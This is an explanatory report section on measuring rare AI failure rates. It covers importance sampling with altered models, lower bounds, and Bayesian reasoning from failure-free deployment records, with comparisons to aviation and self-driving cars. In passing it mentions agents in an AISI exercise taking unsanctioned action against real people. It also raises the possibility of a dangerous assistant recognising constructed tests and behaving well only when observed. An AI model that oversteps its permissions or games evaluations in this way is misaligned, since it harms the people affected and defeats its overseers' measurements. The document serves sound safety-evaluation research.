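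## Estimating failure rates by making failures more likely

Forecasts from near-failures require each prompt's elicitation probability. When that probability is tiny, measuring it by ordinary sampling takes too many replies, and the shortcut that Jones and colleagues used covers only one harmful wording. Importance sampling can estimate the total probability of all harmful wordings. The researcher samples replies from an altered model that fails often, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

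### How importance sampling works

Let P(*y*) be the probability that the real model gives reply *y*, and Q(*y*) the probability that the altered model does. If a reply is 1,000 times as common with the altered model, it should count as a thousandth of a failure, so its weight is P(*y*)/Q(*y*). The estimated failure rate from *n* replies by the altered model is

(1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ) × P(*y*ᵢ)/Q(*y*ᵢ)

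where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because Q cancels:

Σ Q(*y*) × *h*(*y*) × P(*y*)/Q(*y*) = Σ *h*(*y*) × P(*y*)

The right side is the real failure rate. This works only if the altered model can produce every failure that the real one can.

Suppose a model has two possible replies to a prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, and gives the harmful answer with probability one in a million. The altered model gives the harmful answer half the time, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. If 510 of 1,000 replies are harmful, the estimate is 510 × 0.000002/1,000, or 1.02 in a million. Its standard error is about 3% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need a billion replies to be as precise.

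With only two possible replies, the researcher could read the probability of the harmful one directly from the model. Anyone with access to a real model's word probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of one particular reply, but there are too many possible replies to list all the harmful ones and add up their probabilities. Importance sampling estimates that sum from a sample of replies.

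### How one weight can ruin the estimate

Now suppose there are two harmful replies, with a combined probability of 10 in a million, and the alteration makes only one of them more common.

| Harmful reply | Probability, real model | Probability, altered model | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.000002 |
| B | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 |

A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model has a 99.9% chance of not containing B. Without B, the estimate is about one in a million, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.1% of samples, a single B raises the estimate to 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. Averaging many samples would cancel these errors, but the researcher has only one sample.

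The researcher would probably not notice the problem. In a typical sample, every failure is A and has the same weight, so the standard error still looks like 3%. Kish's formula, which gave the effective sample size of reweighted logs, would show no loss of information among these failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They show that the estimate's variance, divided by the square of the true failure rate, is

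(1/*n*) × [(1 − *g*)/*g* + *D*/*g*]

where *g* is the altered model's failure rate and *D* measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models. With one harmful reply, *g* was 0.5 and *D* was 0, so the bracket was 1. With two, *D* is about 405,000 and the bracket is 810,000. Ordinary sampling from the real model would give 100,000, so this altered model makes the estimate about eight times less efficient, even though it fails half the time.

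Long replies are more likely to have extreme weights, because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio for each word. If every word of a 50-word reply is 1.2 times as likely with the real model as with the altered one, its weight is about 9,100.

### When the altered model never fails

If *n* replies from the altered model contain no failures, the estimate is zero. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the altered model's failure rate, but the real model's rate could be higher. For example, an alteration that makes a model ruder may not make it more likely to leak a password.

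As a precaution, a researcher can draw a share λ of the replies from the real model, a method statisticians call defensive sampling. Every reply is then at least λ times as likely under the mixture as under the real model, so no weight exceeds 1/λ. If the mixture produces no failures, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 3/(λ*n*). With λ at 0.1, this is 30/*n*, ten times the bound of 3/*n* from ordinary sampling. The researcher could claim a bound below 3/*n* only if they knew that the alteration made every way of failing more likely, and a sample without failures is no evidence of that.

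### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* first tested how much can be missed by checking only a single reply. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks. They compared one reply, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one reply each | Queries with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 replies each |
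| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on a single reply, but after 10,000 replies Llama has failed on more queries than Qwen.

An automated judge labeled the replies, and some of its labels may be false alarms. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies 63% of the time. But this judge flagged a reply to only 17.9% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate is similar for all five models, false alarms explain less than a quarter of the 74% of queries with a flagged reply for Llama-3.1-8B.

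To estimate each query's probability of a harmful reply, the researchers altered models by steering. They took the difference between a model's average internal activity on unsafe and safe examples, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, so 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't test estimates of much lower probabilities, because the ordinary sampling used only 10,000 replies. The paper also gives estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody has checked.

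Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely. A penalty limits how far the altered model drifts from the original. The training needs only a related signal that the researcher can raise gradually, not examples of the failure.

The main tests estimated the probability that a particular word appears in a short text, because accurate reference probabilities could be calculated for this even when the word almost never appeared. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even with the training of the altered model included, the method used about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.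 For a more common event, with a probability of 1 in 390, it used about 59 times more, because training takes much more computation than generating a few hundred samples.

The choice of signal can cause under-coverage. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data. A researcher could train the altered model to issue delete commands more often. Some attempts would fail because the agent lacked permission, which would waste samples but not bias the estimate. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, training on delete commands might leave that route under-covered. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust the penalty, and warn that the observed weights can't prove the altered model covers routes it hasn't taken.

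The largest model tested had 2.6 billion weights, and word counts are much simpler than an agent's failures. The method was also less efficient for events that required several words to appear in any order, where it reduced computation by at most 11-fold.

### A guaranteed lower bound

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the failure rate that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. It treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every word. A search follows the branches most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Since these are only some of the harmful replies, their total probability can't exceed the true failure rate.

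This is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a search limited to 1,000 tokens proved that the failure rate for a prompt was at least 4 in 10 million. Nazeri and colleagues calculated the upper bound from ordinary sampling with the Clopper-Pearson formula. With the same number of tokens and no failures, it was 5.2%, about 120,000 times the lower bound.

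In principle, a researcher could get a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracting the total from 1. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, those replies would need a combined probability above 99.9999%. Reaching that total is infeasible when replies are long, because each one is extremely unlikely.

The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. In this experiment, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed chemical names, so even a warning that mentioned one would count.

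### Rare inputs from a known distribution

Failures can also be rare because only a few inputs cause them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case, which they call low probability estimation. They used small models that always gave the same output for the same input, and drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Spanish words. They wanted to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token. They first measured token probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

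Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. If it finds none, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One method splits the activity for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

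This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large for 1 in 10,000 inputs. The method would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. If both are actually large together for 1 in a million inputs, the estimate is 100 times too low, and 65,536 real inputs would probably include no such case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also objects that the method ensures the parts are uncorrelated but not that they are independent.

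*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) used importance sampling on school mathematics problems to measure "five nines" reliability, or at most one failure in 100,000. The problems came from templates with blanks for names and numbers, and each template could produce about 100,000 problems. Failures were concentrated in a few of the values that filled the blanks. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

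The method starts by filling the blanks at random. After each round, it makes the values that appeared in failures more likely, and the final estimate uses weights to correct for this. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer problems than ordinary sampling for an equally narrow interval. Most reductions were below tenfold, and some were close to zero. The 156-fold reduction was for a version of Google's Gemini that answered each problem 16 times and took a majority vote. With four answers per problem, the reduction almost disappeared, because more of the failures were random.

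The lowest failure rates that Kim and colleagues highlight are around 1 in 4,000, far above the 1 in 100,000 that five nines allows. Their confidence intervals assume a normal distribution and aren't guaranteed to contain the true rate 99% of the time, as intended. They checked how often the intervals did contain it and reported only the settings where this was close to 99%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way. When a model never failed in a million samples, they used the ordinary exact upper bound on its failure rate, which was 5.3 in a million.

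| Source | What varies | Result | Rarest probabilities checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Replies to one prompt | Estimate | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Estimate | 1 in 1 billion |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Certain lower bound, ordinary upper bound | No reference value |
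| Wu and Hilton | Inputs from an artificial distribution | Estimate | 1 in 1 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | Problems from a template | Estimate with an approximate interval | About 1 in 4,000 |

None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper bound lower than the one from ordinary sampling.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also makes failures more common, without altering the model. The researcher defines stages on the way to a failure, saves the runs that reach the first stage, and continues multiple copies of each. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent runs reach the first stage. The researcher continues 100 copies of each, and 10 of these 1,000 copies reach the second stage. If the researcher repeats this and 10 of the next 1,000 copies reach the third stage, which is the failure itself, the estimated failure rate is (1/100)³, or one in a million, from 3,000 runs. With 3,000 ordinary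 runs, the chance of seeing even one failure would be 0.3%.

Unlike in the milestone tests of agents, each copy starts from a situation that the agent reached by itself. But copies of the same run share a history, so the estimate is less precise than one from the same number of independent runs. The method also needs a measure of progress toward the failure. If the most likely route to the failure looks harmless until the last step, the researcher may discard the runs that were on it. This measure is often hard to define for language models. Yang and colleagues cite 2019 work by Webb and others, who used splitting to test computer vision models, where a numerical score measured how close an input came to a failure.

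### Chance over situations

When a deployed model meets many kinds of situation, the formula *p* = *q* × *r* becomes a sum:

failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

Importance sampling can estimate the second factor because the model provides the probabilities needed to calculate the weights. Nobody can similarly calculate the probability that someone with a laboratory and a plan for mass murder will type a certain message next year. A researcher can create that situation in a test but has to guess how common it is in order to weight it. If the guess is 1,000 times too low, the situation's contribution to the estimated failure rate will be too low by the same factor.

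Kim and colleagues could calculate their weights because they chose the distribution of problems themselves. If the fraction 2/7 appeared a tenth as often in real users' problems as in the template's, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on those problems would be about a quarter of the measured rate.

Small differences in wording can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to one query rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of them meant as a jailbreak. A precise estimate for the original wording is therefore of little use unless the developer knows how often people will use the paraphrases. Logs can show how common the usual wordings are, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one produces a harmful reply.

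### Access and safety

Steering a model or training it to fail requires access to its weights, and correcting the estimate requires the probability of each reply under both the original and modified models. Researchers who can only use a chatbot's public interface have neither the weights nor these probabilities. Kim and colleagues' method needs less access because it changes the inputs rather than the model.

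For agents, the altered model also has to act in the same environment as the original model. If a simulator supplies the users' messages and the results of tool calls for both models, the probabilities of those messages and results cancel in the weights. The estimate then applies to the simulated environment and could be wrong for the real one.

These tests can also be dangerous. An altered model that fails half the time will attempt about 500 harmful actions in 1,000 runs, and an agent with live internet access could carry some of them out. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations even though nobody had altered them to do so. Researchers should simulate any tool that could cause harm, keep the test system off the internet, and protect the altered weights from theft. For failures such as designing a weapon, a successful reply may itself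 be dangerous, so researchers may have to measure the probability of a harmless substitute. The result then depends on how closely the substitute matches the real failure.

### Importance sampling for the hypothetical assistant

In the near-failure forecast, the worst of the assistant's 100 replayed opportunities had an assumed elicitation probability of one in a billion. Measuring this by ordinary sampling would take billions of replies per opportunity. With a good altered model, the developer might need 1,000 replies per opportunity, or 100,000 altogether.

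Suppose the developer does this and no estimate exceeds one in a billion. If next year's 1,000 opportunities were exactly like these 100, the expected number of catastrophes would be at most one millionth. Even if under-coverage had made every estimate 1,000 times too low, the expected number would still be at most one thousandth.

The upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity is still 8.6%, or 8.6 catastrophes per billion conversations, because more replies to the same 100 opportunities provide no evidence about kinds of opportunity not among them.

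## How much confidence a failure-free record justifies

The developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the hypothetical assistant is to be dangerous, but this requires a prior for the assistant's failure rate per opportunity as well as the failure-free record. The 8.6% upper bound on that rate isn't the probability that the assistant is dangerous. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate by the probability of the record at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

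### Starting from a uniform prior

A uniform prior treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *N* clean interactions, the chance that the next *M* are also clean is

∫(1 − *p*)^(*N* + *M*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *M* + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If *M* equals *N*, the chance is about 50%. If *M* is ten times *N*, it is 9%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would first need to have done so for a billion hours. Similarly, if all five conditions held, the assistant's 10 billion conversations without a catastrophe would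 give it a 50% chance of a second year without one.

This is probably too pessimistic, because a uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini call their own version of this prior rather unrealistic. But with a more favorable prior, most of the confidence comes from the prior. In their example, the goal is a program with an even chance of surviving a million hours, and testers have seen 1,000 hours without a failure. Under one prior they give, this record is just long enough, but the program already had a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before testing, and the test raised it to 50%.

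A developer's record with earlier products also justifies only limited confidence in a new one. If all *n* earlier products have turned out to be safe, and every success rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 86% after five safe models. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

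### Starting from a specific suspicion

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant helps with mass murder in 5% of opportunities, and a 90% chance that it never does. In the original record, before the replay, the monitor read 100 opportunities. With all versions pooled, these were equivalent to about 33 independent ones. The monitor would have caught half of any failures.

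With a dangerous assistant, each independent opportunity has a 2.5% chance of producing a flagged failure, so the chance of a clean record is 0.975³³, or 43%. A safe assistant always produces a clean record. The probability that the assistant is dangerous is therefore

(0.1 × 0.43) / (0.1 × 0.43 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.6%

Ten billion clean conversations have only halved the suspicion that the assistant is dangerous, because just 33 independent opportunities count as evidence. Next year's 1,000 opportunities would bring 2.3 catastrophes on average, which combines a 95.4% chance that the assistant is safe and causes none with a 4.6% chance that it is dangerous and causes about 50.

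Reducing the suspicion to 1% would take 95 independent opportunities with no detected failure using this monitor, or 47 using one that caught every failure. A developer can use such numbers to decide whether more testing is worth a delay.

The result depends strongly on how often a dangerous assistant would act on an opportunity. The table keeps the prior suspicion at 10% and varies only this rate.

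| Failure rate per opportunity if dangerous | Chance of a clean record if dangerous | Probability that the assistant is dangerous, after the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 77 billion |
| 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 43% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 85% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 9.9% |

A clean record is strong evidence against an assistant that helps cause a catastrophe at nearly every opportunity, but almost no evidence against one that does so once in 1,000 opportunities. At that rate, the assistant would still cause about one catastrophe in a year with 1,000 opportunities.

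How much confidence the record justifies also depends on the prior. At a rate of 5%, the same record lowers a 50% suspicion to 30% and a 1% suspicion to 0.4%, so two people who disagreed widely before seeing it will still disagree afterwards.

### Flight software

Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

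In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

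Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the test. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

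Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version gets one input in a million wrong and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

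Testing may not reveal this dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 300. An AI developer also assumes independence when it multiplies a filter's miss rate by the rate at which its model fails to refuse.

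Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates are testable for one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely in real use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years. Butler and Finelli doubted that aircraft control systems could benefit from this.

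An AI assistant's dangerous opportunities may be more suitable. The hypothetical assistant gets about 1,000 a year, so 300,000 constructed ones would equal three centuries of use. If the assistant handled all of them safely, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it would cause less than one expected catastrophe per century. The constructed opportunities would have to resemble the real ones and be independent of each other, and 300,000 variations on a few scenarios would not be independent.

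Certification bodies responded to this problem by not requiring numerical failure rates. The document that governed airliner software set out good development practice instead, on the grounds that the available methods couldn't give enough confidence in a numerical rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't provide that confidence either. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious and didn't let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also needed a separate safety system.

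### Self-driving cars

Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives a benchmark for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, working for the research organization RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), they would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Injury rates take far fewer miles to bound. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars do at least as well.

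Showing that a self-driving car is modestly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's estimate that it takes about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one. About 43 people would die over that distance if the cars were exactly that safe.

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough to make the first of these comparisons possible. By the end of June 2026, they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. On its safety data page, the company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95%.

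Those figures imply about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. The 95% upper bound on a count of three is 7.8, which would still put Waymo's rate 87% below the human benchmark, so chance alone can hardly explain the difference. The main remaining doubt is whether the benchmark is fair.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national average for human drivers, about three deaths would occur in 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, still just above the human average. With one death, the upper bound would be 1.76.

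The national average is also a rough benchmark, since it includes highways and country roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The mileage comes from several software versions, so pooling it requires assuming that later versions are no worse.

The same record therefore supports a confident conclusion about crashes with injuries but is barely large enough to support any conclusion about deaths. An AI developer could similarly have enough data for a confident conclusion about how often its model lies about tool use, but barely enough for any conclusion about mass-casualty attacks.

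### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

A complete prior contains more detail than anyone can justify. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a car is very safe, but no good way to decide exactly how to divide the other 10% among the possible failure rates. When the data contain few or no failures, this invented detail can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using the least favorable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) traces the method to work by Bishop and others in 2011 and by Strigini and Povyakalo in 2013, which Zhao and others extended.

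Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a goal that the designers aimed for. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most a less demanding limit, *p*. Among the unacceptable rates, those just above *p* are the most likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts all the doubt there. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε itself is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts all the favorable belief there. After *n* clean miles, the confidence is

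θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives

*n* ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the human death rate, with a design goal of one-hundredth of that rate. The table adds two more values of θ, using the same formula.

| Prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
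| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost the same distance as RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor with a strong prior belief needs only a quarter of that distance, because there is less doubt to remove. The assessor in the bottom row already has 95% confidence and needs no driving at all, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether the prior belief is justified.

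Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The method also prevents an assessor from claiming confidence in a rate below ε, however far the cars drive without a death, because the assessor has stated no belief about such rates.

A single death can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a safety claim. After one death, an assessor with a 90% prior belief needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

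Salako and Muhammad argue that assessors don't have to hold this strange prior, which puts all the doubt at a single point. An assessor couldn't have chosen the worst prior in advance, because it depends on the data. But it is consistent with what the assessor did believe, and a claim that holds under it also holds under every other prior that fits those beliefs.

The developer's suspicion about the hypothetical assistant was already close to a worst case of this kind. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the assistant never misuses an opportunity, and asks whether its failure rate is above 5%. The clean record is less likely at any rate above 5% than at 5% itself, so the probability that the rate is above 5%, given that record, can't exceed 4.6%.

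Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question may be too favorable for another. The developer would have to put the 10% doubt at a rate of about 6% to find the highest expected number of catastrophes. The difference hardly matters here, since the expected number for next year is 2.3 at either rate.

### Why a clean record still counts

A long record without failures rules out frequent failures, provided that the monitoring would have caught them. This is useful even when catastrophes are the main concern, because many systems that engineers thought were sound have failed within days. Such a record is also good evidence against a strong disposition to cause harm, like those in the top rows of the table of suspicions.

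A failure-free record justifies more confidence when there are independent reasons to think the system may never fail. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with aircraft. A new type might complete 1,000 test flights before certification, but those tests alone can't support a claim about 62 million flights, a total that the Airbus A320 series had already passed. If careful verification justifies a high probability that the software has no faults, the chance of failure-free operation is at least that high, however long the aircraft fly.

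The next table compares a uniform prior with one that assigns 90% probability to the system never failing. As before, the second prior assigns the remaining 10% to the least favorable failure rate for each period.

| Length of next period, relative to the clean record | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Lowest chance of no failure, 90% belief that the system never fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 91% | 99.6% |
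| Equal | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 times | 9% | 92.7% |
| 100 times | 1% | 90.5% |

In the last column, the clean record raises the chance from 90% to 99.6% for short periods, but almost all the confidence over long periods comes from the prior belief. This is an argument for confidence bootstrapping, which regulators could apply to a growing fleet of aircraft in six-month steps.

A clean record can be combined with other evidence by multiplying the odds that the system is dangerous by the probability of the new evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. After the original record, the odds that the assistant is dangerous are 0.048 to 1. Suppose it then passes 100 independent constructed tests, with people checking every reply. A dangerous assistant would pass them all with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the odds fall to 0.0003 to 1 and the probability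 that the assistant is dangerous falls to about 0.03%.

This multiplication is valid only if the constructed tests would expose the same disposition. If a dangerous assistant treated them as exercises and always refused, passing them would provide no evidence of safety, and the probability would stay at 4.6%.

Adding more evidence also has diminishing returns. In the winter-to-summer example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter scenarios hardly raise it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise expected that combining a good development process with a long failure-free test would give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

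### When the assumptions may be wrong

According to the table of suspicions, the probability that the assistant always helps with mass murder has fallen from 10% to 1 in 77 billion. That figure is too low to believe because it ignores the chance that the monitor can't recognize this kind of catastrophe at all. Suppose that chance is 1%. An assistant that always helped would then have at least a 1% chance of a clean record, and the probability that this assistant always helps would be about 1 in 900. Reading a million more opportunities with the same monitor wouldn't lower that probability further.

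Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the general argument in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, which concerns scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety analysis gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the event *X* if the analysis is sound (*A*). The total probability of *X* also includes a second product, the chance that the analysis is flawed multiplied by the probability of *X* in that case. If P(*X* | *A*) is far smaller than the chance of a flaw, this second product can make up most of the total.

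If next year's opportunities were exactly like the 100 that the developer had replayed, the expected number of catastrophes, calculated by importance sampling, would be no more than one millionth. But suppose there is a 1% chance that they differ in an important way, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if they do. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to lower its figure to one billionth would leave the total almost unchanged, so the developer would gain far more by checking whether next year's opportunities are like the replayed ones.

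This argument doesn't show that the risk is high. A flawed analysis can have a correct conclusion, and P(*X* | not *A*) may be tiny. If a spelling checker's safety analysis contained a mistake, a mass-casualty event would still be very unlikely. The argument is strongest for systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe if the reassuring analysis were wrong. Someone who rejects it for an AI system therefore needs reasons to think the system would be safe even if the analysis were wrong.

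Littlewood and Strigini proposed a simpler, more cautious rule in 1993. An engineer estimates the probability that each modeling assumption holds and assumes the system fails whenever one doesn't. If there is a 1% chance that an assumption is false, the engineer can't claim a probability of failure below 1%. The rule quickly becomes demanding when there are several assumptions. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five conditions behind the rule of three, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it is only 77% sure that all five hold.

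All of these bounds also assume that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it.

Doubts about how the data were collected and judged become relatively more important as the amount of data grows. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. This made the number of tests less of a limit, but engineers had to worry more about whether the test equipment worked and whether the program that judged the results was right. AI developers with billions of logs and an imperfect monitor have the same problem.

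### Deployment evidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A failure-free deployment record can support a claim in a safety case about one failure type, one range of uses and one set of model versions. The safety case also has to justify its estimates of how reliably the monitor detects that failure and how many opportunities the failure had to occur, because neither can be established from the size of the log alone.

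In the 2026 documents discussed earlier, OpenAI uses deployment data mainly to measure and forecast misbehavior common enough to count, and relies on other methods for rarer failures. This use of the data is more defensible than treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety.

The definition of a catastrophe can also differ between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under the EU's AI Act and overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A record could be failure-free under one definition and contain a failure under the other, so anyone citing the record in a safety case has to say which definition applies.

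Developers who follow recommended practices still need such an argument. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that engineers still disagreed about what failure rate anyone could claim for software built to the IEC 61508 safety standard. They also thought that evidence of good practice mainly raises the probability that software has no faults at all, which is different from showing that its failure rate is low but nonzero. Using the evidence this way is difficult for AI models because nobody can yet verify that a model has no harmful dispositions.

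When the evidence can't support the required failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. The operator can deploy the system and admit that confidence in it is limited, decide not to deploy it, or set a less strict requirement for its early use. They consider the last a social and political decision about acceptable risk. For the hypothetical assistant, it would mean deciding whether a 4.6% chance of about 50 catastrophes next year is acceptable. Most people would want that chance to be much lower before the service continued.
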